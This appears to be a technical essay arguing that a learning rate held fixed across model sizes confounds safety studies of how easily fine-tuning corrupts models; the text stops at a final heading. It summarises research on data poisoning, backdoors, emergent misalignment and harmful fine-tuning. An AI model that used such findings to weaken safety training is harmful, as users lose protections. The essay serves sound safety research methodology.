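# Fixed learning rates as a confound when comparing how easily models of different sizes are changed by fine-tuning

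## Fine-tuning, learning rates and what it means for a model to be susceptible

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually on a small dataset and for one purpose. It can also make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that two models complied with more unsafe instructions after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless question-and-answer data. To learn which models change most, safety researchers fine-tune several sizes on the same data, often with the same learning rate (the number that sets how far each training step moves a model's weights). *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reported that larger models pick up harmful behaviour faster than smaller ones, whereas *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024)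 reported that larger models hold on more strongly to what they learned in their original training. It is unclear how much of either trend comes from size and how much from the learning rate, since a rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the training step

A language model has billions of numbers called weights, which it uses to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the weights over a vast body of text to make each token that actually came next more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, the average of −log p(next token | text so far), which would be zero if the model gave every true token a probability of 1.

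Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, the average of −log p(y | x), on a much smaller set of prompts x and answers y. This loss does not distinguish good answers from bad ones, so if the pairs are harmful requests with compliant replies, it falls as the model becomes more likely to comply. In data poisoning, a small share of harmful examples is mixed into otherwise ordinary data. Bowen and colleagues used sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100, were harmful.

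Training proceeds in steps. At each step the procedure takes a batch of examples and works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This is the gradient, g. It then moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − η × g

where η is the learning rate. The batch size is the number of examples per step, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset.

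Researchers choose these settings very differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used one epoch over 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which makes 43 steps. Bowen and colleagues ran five epochs over 5,000 examples in batches of four, which makes 6,250 steps if four was the total across their processors. Their learning rate also fell linearly from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero, so the average rate was half the starting rate. The step counts then differ by a factor of about 145, although the datasets are nearly the same size, so the number of epochs alone is a poor measure of how much training a model has had.

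### What Adam does to a step

Under the simple rule above, a weight with a steep gradient takes a long step, and steepness varies a good deal between layers and between models. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, removed most of that dependence. Their optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into steps) keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of recent squared gradients. After a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, the weight moves by

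−η × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The ratio m/√v determines how far a weight moves for a given η. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and roughly the same size from batch to batch, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so the ratio is about 1 or −1 and the weight moves by about η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks towards zero while v does not, and the weight moves less. Multiplying every gradient by 100 does not change the step, because the factor cancels. The step can exceed η in rare cases, such as when a weight's gradient has been zero at every earlier step, but under the default settings that Kingma and Ba recommend it cannot exceed about 3.2η.

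Adam remains among the most common optimizers, according to the *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025), and Bowen and colleagues used AdamW, a close variant that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. With these optimizers, the learning rate (η) roughly sets how far each weight moves per step. At η = 5 × 10⁻⁵, a typical weight moves by at most about 0.00005 per step, whether the model has one billion weights or seventy billion. Fixing η across model sizes therefore fixes how far each weight moves, but not how far the model's output moves. In a wider model, more weights feed into each output, so the same change per weight can move the output further. This is why the best learning rate tends to fall as width grows.

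### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. The expense is considerable, since each fine-tuned copy is as large as the original, and much of the safety literature uses a cheaper method instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned model uses

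W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Only A and B change in training. The number r, the rank, is small: Bowen and colleagues used 16, and Schreiber and Goldstein used 32. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the original before the first step.

The reduction in trainable numbers grows with the size of the matrix. For a square matrix 4,096 on a side, a rank of 32 gives 262,144 trainable numbers in place of about 16.8 million, or one for every 64 in the full matrix. At 8,192 on a side, it gives one for every 128. A study that uses the same rank for all its models therefore trains a smaller share of the larger ones, although Hu and colleagues found that very low ranks can be enough even for very wide models.

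The scale α multiplies the added part, BA. Hu and colleagues note that with Adam, and with suitably scaled starting values, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, so they fixed α. Comparing the learning rates of two LoRA studies therefore requires checking α as well. Schreiber and Goldstein's α of 64 at rank 32, for example, doubles the contribution of BA.

Learning rates do not carry over between full fine-tuning and LoRA either. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, written for users of the company's fine-tuning service, LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. People often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA, and then wrongly conclude that it works poorly. A fixed learning rate could lead to a similar mistake when comparing models of different sizes.

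### Width, depth and parameter count

One model can be larger than another in width, depth or parameter count. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, each layer passes a vector of numbers to the next. The length of that vector is the model's width, or hidden size, written n, and depth is the number of layers. The parameter count, the "8B" in a model's name, is the total number of weights. It grows roughly as depth times width squared, because most of the weights are in matrices whose sides are proportional to n.

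Meta's Llama models are a convenient example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the figures for the three largest, and *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), an unrelated study, gives those for the two smallest.

| Model | Width n | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 2,048 | 16 |
| Llama 3B | 3,072 | 28 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 32 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 80 |
| Llama 405B | 16,384 | 126 |

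Between the 1B and the 70B model, the parameter count grows about seventyfold, the depth fivefold and the width fourfold, so any correction to the learning rate depends on which measure of size it uses. The 70B model would need a quarter of the 1B model's rate if the best rate were inversely proportional to width, but a seventieth if it were inversely proportional to parameter count. These measures diverge further across model families. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has the same width as Llama 1B but 28 layers, according to *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). Safety studies nearly always plot parameter count as the measure of size. Schreiber and Goldstein do so even for mixture-of-experts models, counting all the weights although these models use only a fraction of them on any one token.

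### Measuring susceptibility

Susceptibility is how much a safety-relevant behaviour changes under a stated amount of fine-tuning. Researchers measure it in several ways that do not convert into one another.

The StrongREJECT score, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, rates answers to harmful requests. A second language model reads each answer, decides whether it is a refusal, and grades it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both grades to run from 0 to 1, the score is

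(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Bowen and colleagues measure a model's susceptibility as the score of its answers after fine-tuning minus the score before. An answer scores 0 if it is a refusal or if its content is neither specific nor convincing. An answer that does not refuse and is rated 4 and 3 on those two qualities scores 0.625. On 1,361 answers that human raters had also judged, the score differed from the human verdict by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.580 for the older method of searching the text for refusal phrases.

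Souly and colleagues designed the score to measure capability as well as willingness, which makes sense for judging misuse but complicates comparisons between model sizes. A large model usually knows more than a small one, so once both have stopped refusing, the large one can score higher without being more compliant. Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning does not correct for this, because a model that refused everything at the start has a baseline of zero, no matter how much it knew.

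Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task, such as writing insecure code. Studies mostly measure it by having a judge model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless it is) and for coherence, then counting the misaligned answers. Usually, as in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The resulting percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs and on whether the total includes incoherent answers. In *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, a model fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences gave 918 coherent answers out of 1,200, and 54 of them were misaligned, which is 5.88% of the coherent answers and 4.5% of all answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment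 Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a coherence cut-off of 70, so its rates are not directly comparable with the others. Since heavy fine-tuning can make a model incoherent as well as misaligned, the learning rate can affect both the number of misaligned answers and the number of coherent answers they are divided by.

Schreiber and Goldstein compare average scores rather than percentages. They fine-tune one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, have a judge grade 720 sentence completions from each copy on a scale of 0 to 10, and take the difference between the two averages. This removes the damage that fine-tuning does even on harmless data, which a before-and-after comparison would include.

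The remaining approach measures how well an earlier behaviour survives later training. Ji and colleagues distinguish resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, from rebound, the tendency of a model with deeper safety training to return faster to its pretrained behaviour when further fine-tuning pushes it back. A model that strongly resists changes to its pretrained behaviour may lose its safety training easily, because the safety training came later and used far less data. If so, a larger model could be both harder to align and easier to corrupt, and the claims about size by Ji and colleagues and by Bowen and colleagues would conflict less than they first appear to.

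Even on a single kind of test, whether larger models are more or less susceptible can depend on the behaviour. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, describes one of the few experiments on record, in which larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning aimed at a particular task but less vulnerable to a universal backdoor (a hidden trigger meant to work on any task). Results also vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same 1B Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the seed, and after four epochs the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. One run per model is therefore not enough to establish a difference of that order between models of different sizes.

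### The learning rate as a confound

A confound is a factor that affects the outcome of a comparison and also differs between the things compared, so its effect can be mistaken for the one the researcher meant to study. If a child and an adult take the same number of tablets, the child may react more strongly because the dose is larger for their weight, even if neither body is more sensitive per kilogram.

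The confound is easy to miss because a fixed learning rate is the same for every model, while the rate that suits each model can differ. A model's optimal learning rate, η*, is the one that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples for a given dataset and training recipe. Suppose a researcher trains two models at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and that η* is 10⁻⁴ for the small one and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the large one. The small model then trains at half its optimum and the large one at twice its own. If the large model gives more harmful answers, the researcher cannot tell whether size or the mismatch in rates was responsible.

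The learning rate affects measured harm. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) fine-tuned models on selected harmless examples and found that harmfulness rose to a plateau once the rate exceeded 5 × 10⁻⁵. *DataRx* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for ordinary tasks, found that the higher learning rate generally gave better task accuracy, and the researchers suspect that the cautious rates used in earlier work made fine-tuning look safer than it is. Neither result concerns model size, but both suggest that a model trained well below its optimal learning rate can look robust when it is not. Fraser and colleagues, who studied variation between runs, used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both a 1B and a 7B model, and noted that learning rate and optimizer "have generally not been explored" in the field.

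## Why the best learning rate falls as networks get wider

The effect of width is easiest to work out for a network trained from scratch, whose weights start as random numbers. Take one n-by-n weight matrix W inside a transformer. It receives a vector x of n numbers and produces a vector h = Wx, whose entry number i is

hᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

Normalization layers keep the entries of x at a size of about 1. Developers usually use the standard parameterization, which draws the starting weights at random with mean zero and variance 1/n and trains every layer with a single learning rate. Each starting weight is then about 1/√n in size, and so is each of the n terms that add up to hᵢ. These terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is only about √n times the size of one term, which keeps hᵢ at about 1 whatever the width.

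### One training step

Training upsets this balance. On a single example, the gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ is how fast the loss rises as hᵢ rises. At Adam's first step every weight moves by η, against the sign of its gradient:

ΔWᵢⱼ = −η × sign(δᵢ) × sign(xⱼ)

Putting these changes into the sum for hᵢ multiplies each xⱼ by its own sign, which gives |xⱼ|:

Δhᵢ = −η × sign(δᵢ) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

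No term in the bracket is negative, so the terms add up to about n and the output hᵢ moves by about ηn. If the signs of the weight changes were unrelated to the signs in x, the terms would mostly cancel, as they do with the starting weights, and hᵢ would move by only about η√n.

The table works this through for η = 5 × 10⁻⁵, the starting rate that Bowen and colleagues used.

| Width n | Size of a starting weight | Move in hᵢ if signs were random (η√n) | Move in hᵢ (ηn) | Rate that keeps the move at 0.051 |
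|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.0016 | 0.051 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.205 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.0045 | 0.410 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁶ |

Since hᵢ starts at about 1, a single step changes it by around 5% at width 1,024 and around 41% at width 8,192. To keep the change the same at every width, η has to be proportional to 1/n. At width 8,192, the output changes by about 41% even though each weight changes by less than half a percent of its own size, because the contributions of the starting weights mostly cancel while those of the changes add up.

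Real steps are smaller than this, because a batch averages over many examples with different x and because Adam moves a weight less when its gradient keeps changing sign. Both effects occur at every width, and they would break the 1/n rule only if they were stronger in wide networks than in narrow ones. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, checked this by training GPT-style transformers of several widths and measuring how well the accumulated weight changes aligned with the incoming vectors. The alignment weakened during training, but after about 2,000 batches it still hardly depended on width. So the sum does seem to grow as n, not √n, well beyond the first step.

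### Plain gradient descent

Without Adam, a weight moves by η times its gradient, and the size of the gradient itself depends on width. The rate still has a limit that falls as n grows. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, illustrate it with a tiny network that has one input number x, n hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ) × x

In the standard parameterization each U starts with variance 1 and each V with variance 1/n, so f(x) starts out about as large as x. One training step replaces V with V + ηθU and U with U + ηθV, where θ is a number of ordinary size that depends on the data and the loss. Multiplying out, the new output contains the term

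ηθ × (U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²) × x

The sum of squares is about n, so the output changes by about ηθn. With η = 1 and a width of 4,096, it changes by about 4,000 times θx in one step.

Whether such a jump ruins training depends on the loss. Haas and colleagues show that with squared error, where the gradient equals the prediction error, a huge output produces a huge gradient at the next step and training diverges. The stability ceiling, the learning rate above which training breaks down, is then proportional to 1/n. Language models use cross-entropy, the −log p loss, where the gradient for each output score is the predicted probability minus 0 or 1, so its size never exceeds 1. The output scores can therefore become very large without destabilizing the rest of the network, and the hidden layers set the ceiling. The gradient reaches them through output weights of size 1/√n, so δᵢ is about 1/√n,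 and a step moves hᵢ by about η × (1/√n) × n = η√n. For plain gradient descent with cross-entropy, the ceiling therefore falls as 1/√n.

### Why one rate cannot suit every layer

The 1/n argument applies to matrices that add up n inputs, but not all of a transformer's matrices do. The embedding table turns each token into a vector of n numbers by looking up one row, so changing an embedding entry by η changes the corresponding output entry by η at any width. If a developer cuts the single learning rate by a factor of 16 to keep a wide model's hidden layers stable, the embeddings also learn 16 times more slowly, even though they didn't need the cut. Yang and colleagues found that a transformer of width 8,192 trained worse under the standard parameterization than under their own scheme, even when they had tuned its learning rate. They attribute the difference to this slowdown.

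Their scheme is the maximal-update parameterization, or μP. It sets the starting weights and the learning rate separately for three kinds of weights, so that every layer's output moves by about the same amount per step whatever the width. For Adam the rules are:

| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Adam rate, standard | Adam rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (embeddings) | independent of n | independent of n | η | η |
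| Hidden (n by n) | 1/n | 1/n | η | η/n |
| Output (n numbers to one score per token) | 1/n | 1/n² | η | η/n |

Embeddings keep the full rate for the reason just given, and hidden matrices get η/n to cancel the factor of n derived above. The output matrix also adds up n inputs, so it gets η/n too.

The output weights V need a smaller starting variance because the gradient reaches the last hidden vector through them, so each hidden entry moves in a direction set by the sign of its own output weight. When the output layer multiplies those moves by V, the signs match and the products add up to about |V₁| + … + |Vₙ|. With weights of size 1/√n, that sum is √n, which grows with width. With a variance of 1/n², the weights are of size 1/n and the sum stays at about 1. Transformers also need a change in the attention layers, which compare a query vector with a key vector by multiplying them entry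 by entry and adding up the results. The standard recipe divides that sum by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, assuming the two vectors are unrelated. Training makes them line up, so μP divides by d.

Developers pick a base width n₀ at which μP and the standard parameterization coincide, and give hidden layers the rate η × n₀/n. With a base width of 256, they would train the hidden matrices of a model of width 4,096 at a sixteenth of η and its embeddings at the full η.

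To reduce the compute needed for tuning, a developer can set up a large model in μP, search for the best η on a smaller copy and use the same η for the large model. Yang and colleagues did this for a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model of width 4,096. They searched on a copy of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, using 7% as much compute as the final training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original GPT-3 settings. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and ran at lower numerical precision, so not all of the gap is due to μP. In a translation experiment, training diverged when they copied the best settings from a quarter-width model to the full model under the standard parameterization. Under μP, the copied settings gave a median translation score of 35.33, slightly better than the 35.00 they got by using the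 same compute to tune the full model directly.

### How far the optimum moves in practice

The optimal rate need not fall as fast as the derivation suggests. Yang and colleagues trained simple image classifiers with plain gradient descent and found that the best rate dropped roughly tenfold as width grew 32-fold, from 256 to 8,192. Under a 1/n rule it would have dropped 32-fold, and under a 1/√n rule about sixfold.

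The optimal rate also falls with width in language models. Haas and colleagues trained GPT-style models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and width 4,096 with Adam, and found that the optimal rate fell as about 1/√n. When they removed the trainable scale factors from the normalization layers, it fell closer to 1/n. Each scale factor multiplies a single entry of a vector, so, as with an embedding, an update changes its output by about η at any width. Cutting the rate as 1/n would therefore leave the scale factors almost untrained in a wide model. They also made training stable at higher rates. Nearly all current language models have these scale factors, so 1/√n is probably the better guess for an ordinary transformer.

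The most recent measurements come from Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*. Hybrid models combine transformer layers with state-space layers, which process long texts with less computation. The researchers trained seven architectures at three widths with AdamW, over a grid of learning rates, and recorded which rate gave the lowest training loss.

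| Architecture | Best rate, width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only, standard | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Four hybrids with merged layers, standard | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Alternating hybrid, and state-space only, standard | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| All seven, μP | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the pure transformer, a fourfold increase in width cut the best rate tenfold, which is steeper than 1/n. For the hybrids, it cut the rate about threefold. Neither figure is precise, because neighbouring rates on the grid differ by a factor of about three. For the architectures in the third row, the grid stopped at 0.003, so their true optimum may be lower. The runs were also only 2,000 steps long and used one random seed. Still, the best rate fell with width for all seven, and it fell in larger tests too. On 500 million tokens of web text, and on a copy of Nvidia's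 Nemotron-H design, the best standard rate again fell from 0.003 to 0.001. Reusing the small model's rate on the large one raised the loss by 1.1 to 8.7% on the web text and by 1.9% on the Nemotron-H design. Across pairs of layer types, the stability ceiling also fell, from between 0.3 and 1.0 at width 128 to between 0.03 and 0.1 at width 2,048.

The μP row shows a best rate of 1.0 at every width, but that is the rate before division by the width, n. The rate for the hidden matrices still fell with width, from 1/256 (about 0.004) in the narrowest models to 1/1,024 (about 0.001) in the widest. Those rates are close to the ones that worked best for most of the hybrids under the standard parameterization.

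Researchers can also skip the theory and fit a formula to the optimum. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters under the standard parameterization and found that the best rate followed

η* = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They kept the ratio of width to depth the same at every size, so N grew roughly as the cube of the width, and N^(−0.22) is roughly n^(−0.67). That lies between 1/√n and 1/n.

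If the best learning rate scales as 1/n, Llama 70B's would be a quarter of Llama 1B's. Under 1/√n it would be half, and under the fitted formula about 0.4, although that extrapolates far beyond the sizes the formula was fitted on. Training both models from scratch at the same rate would therefore make the larger model's rate roughly two to four times too high relative to the smaller model's.

### How well μP holds the optimum still

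A proof that μP keeps the optimal rate constant came only recently, and for a much simpler network than a transformer. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) considers a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinearities between them, trained on squared error. Every training step uses the whole dataset, and the first and last matrices stay frozen at their random starting values. After one step, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. Under μP, every term beyond the linear one vanishes as the width n grows, so the loss becomes a parabola in η and the optimal rate converges to a fixed positive value. The gap to that value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Under the standard parameterization, the larger output weights inflate the polynomial's terms, and the optimal rate goes to zero.

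Hayou extends the μP result to any fixed number of steps, assuming that the infinitely wide network has a single best rate. For networks with nonlinear layers and for Adam, there are experiments but no proof. Hayou's simulations with the standard parameterization show the best rate falling at close to 1/n, but they use squared error, the loss under which Haas and colleagues find the steep 1/n ceiling. The simulations are therefore weak evidence for how fast the best rate falls in language models, which use cross-entropy.

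In real language models the evidence is mixed. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024), in *u-μP*, found that the published μP recipe kept the best learning rate constant across widths in the training set-up of *Tensor Programs V*, which used a constant learning rate and so many passes over a small text that the models overfitted. In a more standard Llama set-up, the best rate changed with width. They kept it constant by removing the trainable scale factors from the normalization layers and making the weight decay (AdamW's shrinking of the weights) independent of the learning rate. Their own scheme, u-μP, also starts all weights, activations and gradients at a size of about 1, and lowers the embedding learning rate as 1/√n, whereas μP leaves it constant. With u-μP, the best rate at width 256 was also about the best at width 4,096.

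Seo and colleagues found that with plain μP, the best learning rate for hybrids stayed constant as width grew. But the hybrids failed the usual check for a correct set-up, which is that the vectors inside the network stay the same size as width grows. This makes it less clear why μP works. Seo and colleagues attribute part of the effect to Adam, which divides each gradient by its typical size. The rate also doesn't need to be exact, since in the Nemotron-H tests rates of 1, 3 and 5 all gave losses within about 3% of the best.

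Depth is a harder case than width. In Hayou's formula for the best rate after one step, doubling the number of trained layers halves the rate, and μP does not correct for this. Seo and colleagues saw no shift between 4 and 32 layers, although a grid this coarse would miss a small one. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) adds rules for depth to μP. When a model is made m times deeper, what each layer adds to the running vector is multiplied by m^(−α) and the hidden learning rate by m^(α−1), with α anywhere between ½ and 1. At α = ½, a model four times as deep gets half the contribution per layer and half the rate. With these rules, the best rate before scaling stayed the same across both width and depth.

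The best learning rate also depends on training length and batch size, even for a single model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it shifted when they trained for longer or used larger batches, but that the same base rate stayed optimal if they multiplied it by √(batch ratio / token ratio). Under this rule, training on four times as many tokens at the same batch size halves the best rate, and using a batch four times as large over the same tokens doubles it. Zhou and colleagues' exponent of −0.35 gives a somewhat gentler fall with training length than this rule's −0.5.

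There is little theory about long training. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, prove that copying the small model's rate adds little to the loss, compared with the difference that width makes, if the number of steps grows more slowly than √n, where n is the width. Their network has one trainable matrix and no nonlinearity. At width 4,096, √n is 64, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps or more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so transfer may well work for longer runs, but nobody has proved it for anything like a language model. Sakai and Imaizumi also construct a case where the optimal rate converges as width grows but copying it still does badly by this measure, because the loss differs so little between widths that even a small error in the rate matters by comparison.

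Weight decay also matters in longer training runs. AdamW as usually implemented multiplies the decay by the learning rate, so dividing the hidden-layer learning rate by n also divides the decay by n. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compensate by multiplying the decay setting, λ, by n. Decay takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps to shrink the weights substantially, which may be why Seo and colleagues changed the loss by at most 0.4% when they removed it from 2,000-step runs. At η = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.01, that is two million steps. Bowen and colleagues took 6,250, so decay is unlikely to matter much in fine-tuning.

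The most serious challenge to μP comes from the largest of these tests. Zhou and colleagues trained models of 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with settings transferred by μP from a 2-billion-parameter model and once with the single rate from their fitted formula. The single rate gave clearly better scores on two knowledge benchmarks at both sizes. They also searched for separate best rates for the embeddings, the hidden layers and the output layer, and gained almost nothing over a single rate. This counts against the claim that a single rate trains some layers too slowly, but it is consistent with the best rate falling as models grow, since their formula includes that fall.

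### Starting from pretrained weights

All of these results concern networks that start from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. Part of the derivation still applies. The argument that a weight change of η produces an output change of ηn used only Adam's update rule and the size of the entries in x, and a wide pretrained model also sums over many entries. So there is some reason to expect the same learning rate to disturb a wider pretrained model more at each step.

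How much disturbance is too much depends on whether the network is pretrained. A random network has no useful features to lose and has to build them from scratch, whereas a pretrained one can lose useful features if training moves them far. Fine-tuning also can't use the full μP recipe, because half of it concerns the starting weights. LoRA adds another difference, because it trains two thin matrices in place of the n-by-n one.

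Yang and colleagues warn that their method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, because the best settings then depend on avoiding overfitting as well as on training speed. Seo and colleagues saw this in their shortest experiments, which went over a small text about seven times. With μP, a learning rate of 1.0 gave the lowest loss on the training text, but 0.1 gave the lowest loss on held-out text.

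## How the best learning rate moves with model size in fine-tuning

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of full fine-tuning for a single trainable layer under a simplified Adam. It finds that the best learning rate falls as 1/n, where n is the model's width, as it does in training from scratch. LoRA needs a separate calculation because it trains only the thin matrices A and B. Since B starts at zero, width has no effect on the first step.

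### The first steps of a LoRA run

The matrix A maps the input vector x, which has n entries, to a shorter vector z = Ax with r entries. The matrix B maps z to n outputs, which are then multiplied by α/r. The entries of A start as random numbers of size about 1/√n, so each entry of z has size about 1 at any width n, like the outputs of a full matrix.

At the first step A does not move, because its gradient has to pass through B, which is zero. Each entry of B moves by η against the sign of its gradient. As in the full matrix, the signs line up and the terms add, but there are only r of them. Each output entry therefore moves by about

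(α/r) × r × η = ηα

The first fine-tuning step changes a LoRA model by about the same amount whether its width n is 1,024 or 8,192.

From the second step on, A moves too. Each of its entries changes by about η, with signs that match those of x, so each entry of z changes by about ηn. This change reaches the output through B, whose entries are still only about η in size, and moves the output by about

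(α/r) × r × η × ηn = η²αn

This contribution does grow with width. It is ηn times the size of the change B makes by itself, so it matters little when η is well below 1/n and dominates when η is well above 1/n.

| Width n | ηn at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ | ηn at a rate of 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 4,096 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 8,192 | 0.41 | 8.2 |

When the two contributions are added, an early step at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ moves the widest model's output only about a third more than the narrowest model's. At 10⁻³, it moves the widest model's output about 4.5 times as much as the narrowest's.

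The low-rate case doesn't stay harmless for long, because B keeps growing. If the gradients kept their signs for t steps, the entries of B would reach about tη and the change in z about tηn. A's contribution would then overtake B's after roughly 1/(ηn) steps, or about five steps at width 4,096 and a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. In practice, gradients change sign and schedules lower the rate, so the crossover comes later, but this estimate doesn't show how much later.

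This order-of-magnitude argument gives powers of n but no reliable constants. If the width-dependent contribution limits the learning rate, η²αn has to stay constant, so η falls as 1/√n and a model four times as wide needs half the rate. If B's own contribution limits it, the rate does not have to fall at all. In both cases, the rate depends less strongly on width than the 1/n scaling of full fine-tuning.

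### How the theory papers treat width

*LoRA+* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) reports a related imbalance in a small model with n inputs, one output and rank 1, trained by plain gradient descent on squared error. Each change in the output splits into parts that come from moving A, moving B and moving both. The part from A contains the squared length of the input x, which grows with n, and the part from B does not. For both of these parts to matter in a wide model, the shared learning rate would have to scale as 1/√n. But at that rate B only reaches a size of about 1/√n after any fixed number of steps, and the total change in the output shrinks towards zero as the model widens.

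A single learning rate therefore can't train both LoRA matrices, A and B, well in a wide model. LoRA+ addresses this by giving A a rate proportional to 1/n, where n is the model's width, and B a rate that doesn't depend on width. The LoRA+ paper reports accuracy gains of 1 to 2% and training up to about twice as fast. Most safety studies use ordinary LoRA with one rate for both matrices, so the split of learning between A and B changes with model width.

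Chen and colleagues come closer to ordinary practice by using a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by η against the sign of its gradient. They assume one trainable LoRA layer, one training example and a fixed number of steps, and let both n and r grow. Their α is the whole multiplier in front of BA. Rewritten with the usual α/r, their theorem implies that each step changes the output by the larger of ηα and η²αn, which agrees with the arithmetic above. They treat the width-dependent term, η²αn, as the limit on the learning rate and conclude that the rate should fall as 1/√n.

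They also considered the opposite starting point, with B random and A zero. A then moves first, the contributions from its n inputs add up, and the learning rate has to fall as 1/n, as in full fine-tuning. In their runs on Llama 1B, the best rate for this version was about the same as for full fine-tuning and more than ten times lower than for the usual version with the 1/r multiplier. The effect of width on a LoRA run therefore depends on which matrix starts at zero, which papers don't always report. Hugging Face's widely used PEFT library starts B at zero.

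These experiments test the predictions about rank much better than those about width. Chen and colleagues swept the learning rate at several ranks in language, vision and image-generation models, but the models differed in architecture and dataset as well as in width. The 1/√n rule for LoRA therefore rests mainly on theory.

### Rank and α

How rank affects the best learning rate depends on the multiplier. With the usual multiplier of α/r and a fixed α, Chen and colleagues predict that the best rate does not depend on rank, and in their sweeps the best rates at different ranks were mostly within a factor of two of each other. With a constant multiplier, the best rate is proportional to 1/√r, so quadrupling the rank halves it.

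Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains the first case. BA is a sum of r pieces, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, and at the first step every piece has the same expected change. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so its expected change doesn't depend on r. In the company's experiments, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, although rank 1 needed a lower one.

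According to the same article, doubling α under Adam has the same effect as doubling B's learning rate and leaving A's alone, so it is a little weaker than doubling the shared rate. By the arithmetic above, a study that doubles α would need to lower its rate by a factor of between √2 and 2 to keep the steps the same size.

Using one learning rate for every rank can also create a false trend across ranks. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it. They prompted a teacher model to love cats, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned a student on the numbers. An earlier study had reported that the student absorbed the preference most strongly at middle ranks. Feng and colleagues set α equal to r, which keeps the multiplier constant but makes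 the best learning rate depend on rank, so they tuned the rate separately at each rank. With tuned rates, the peak disappeared and the preference weakened steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 training examples, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained with full fine-tuning.

### The Thinking Machines rule

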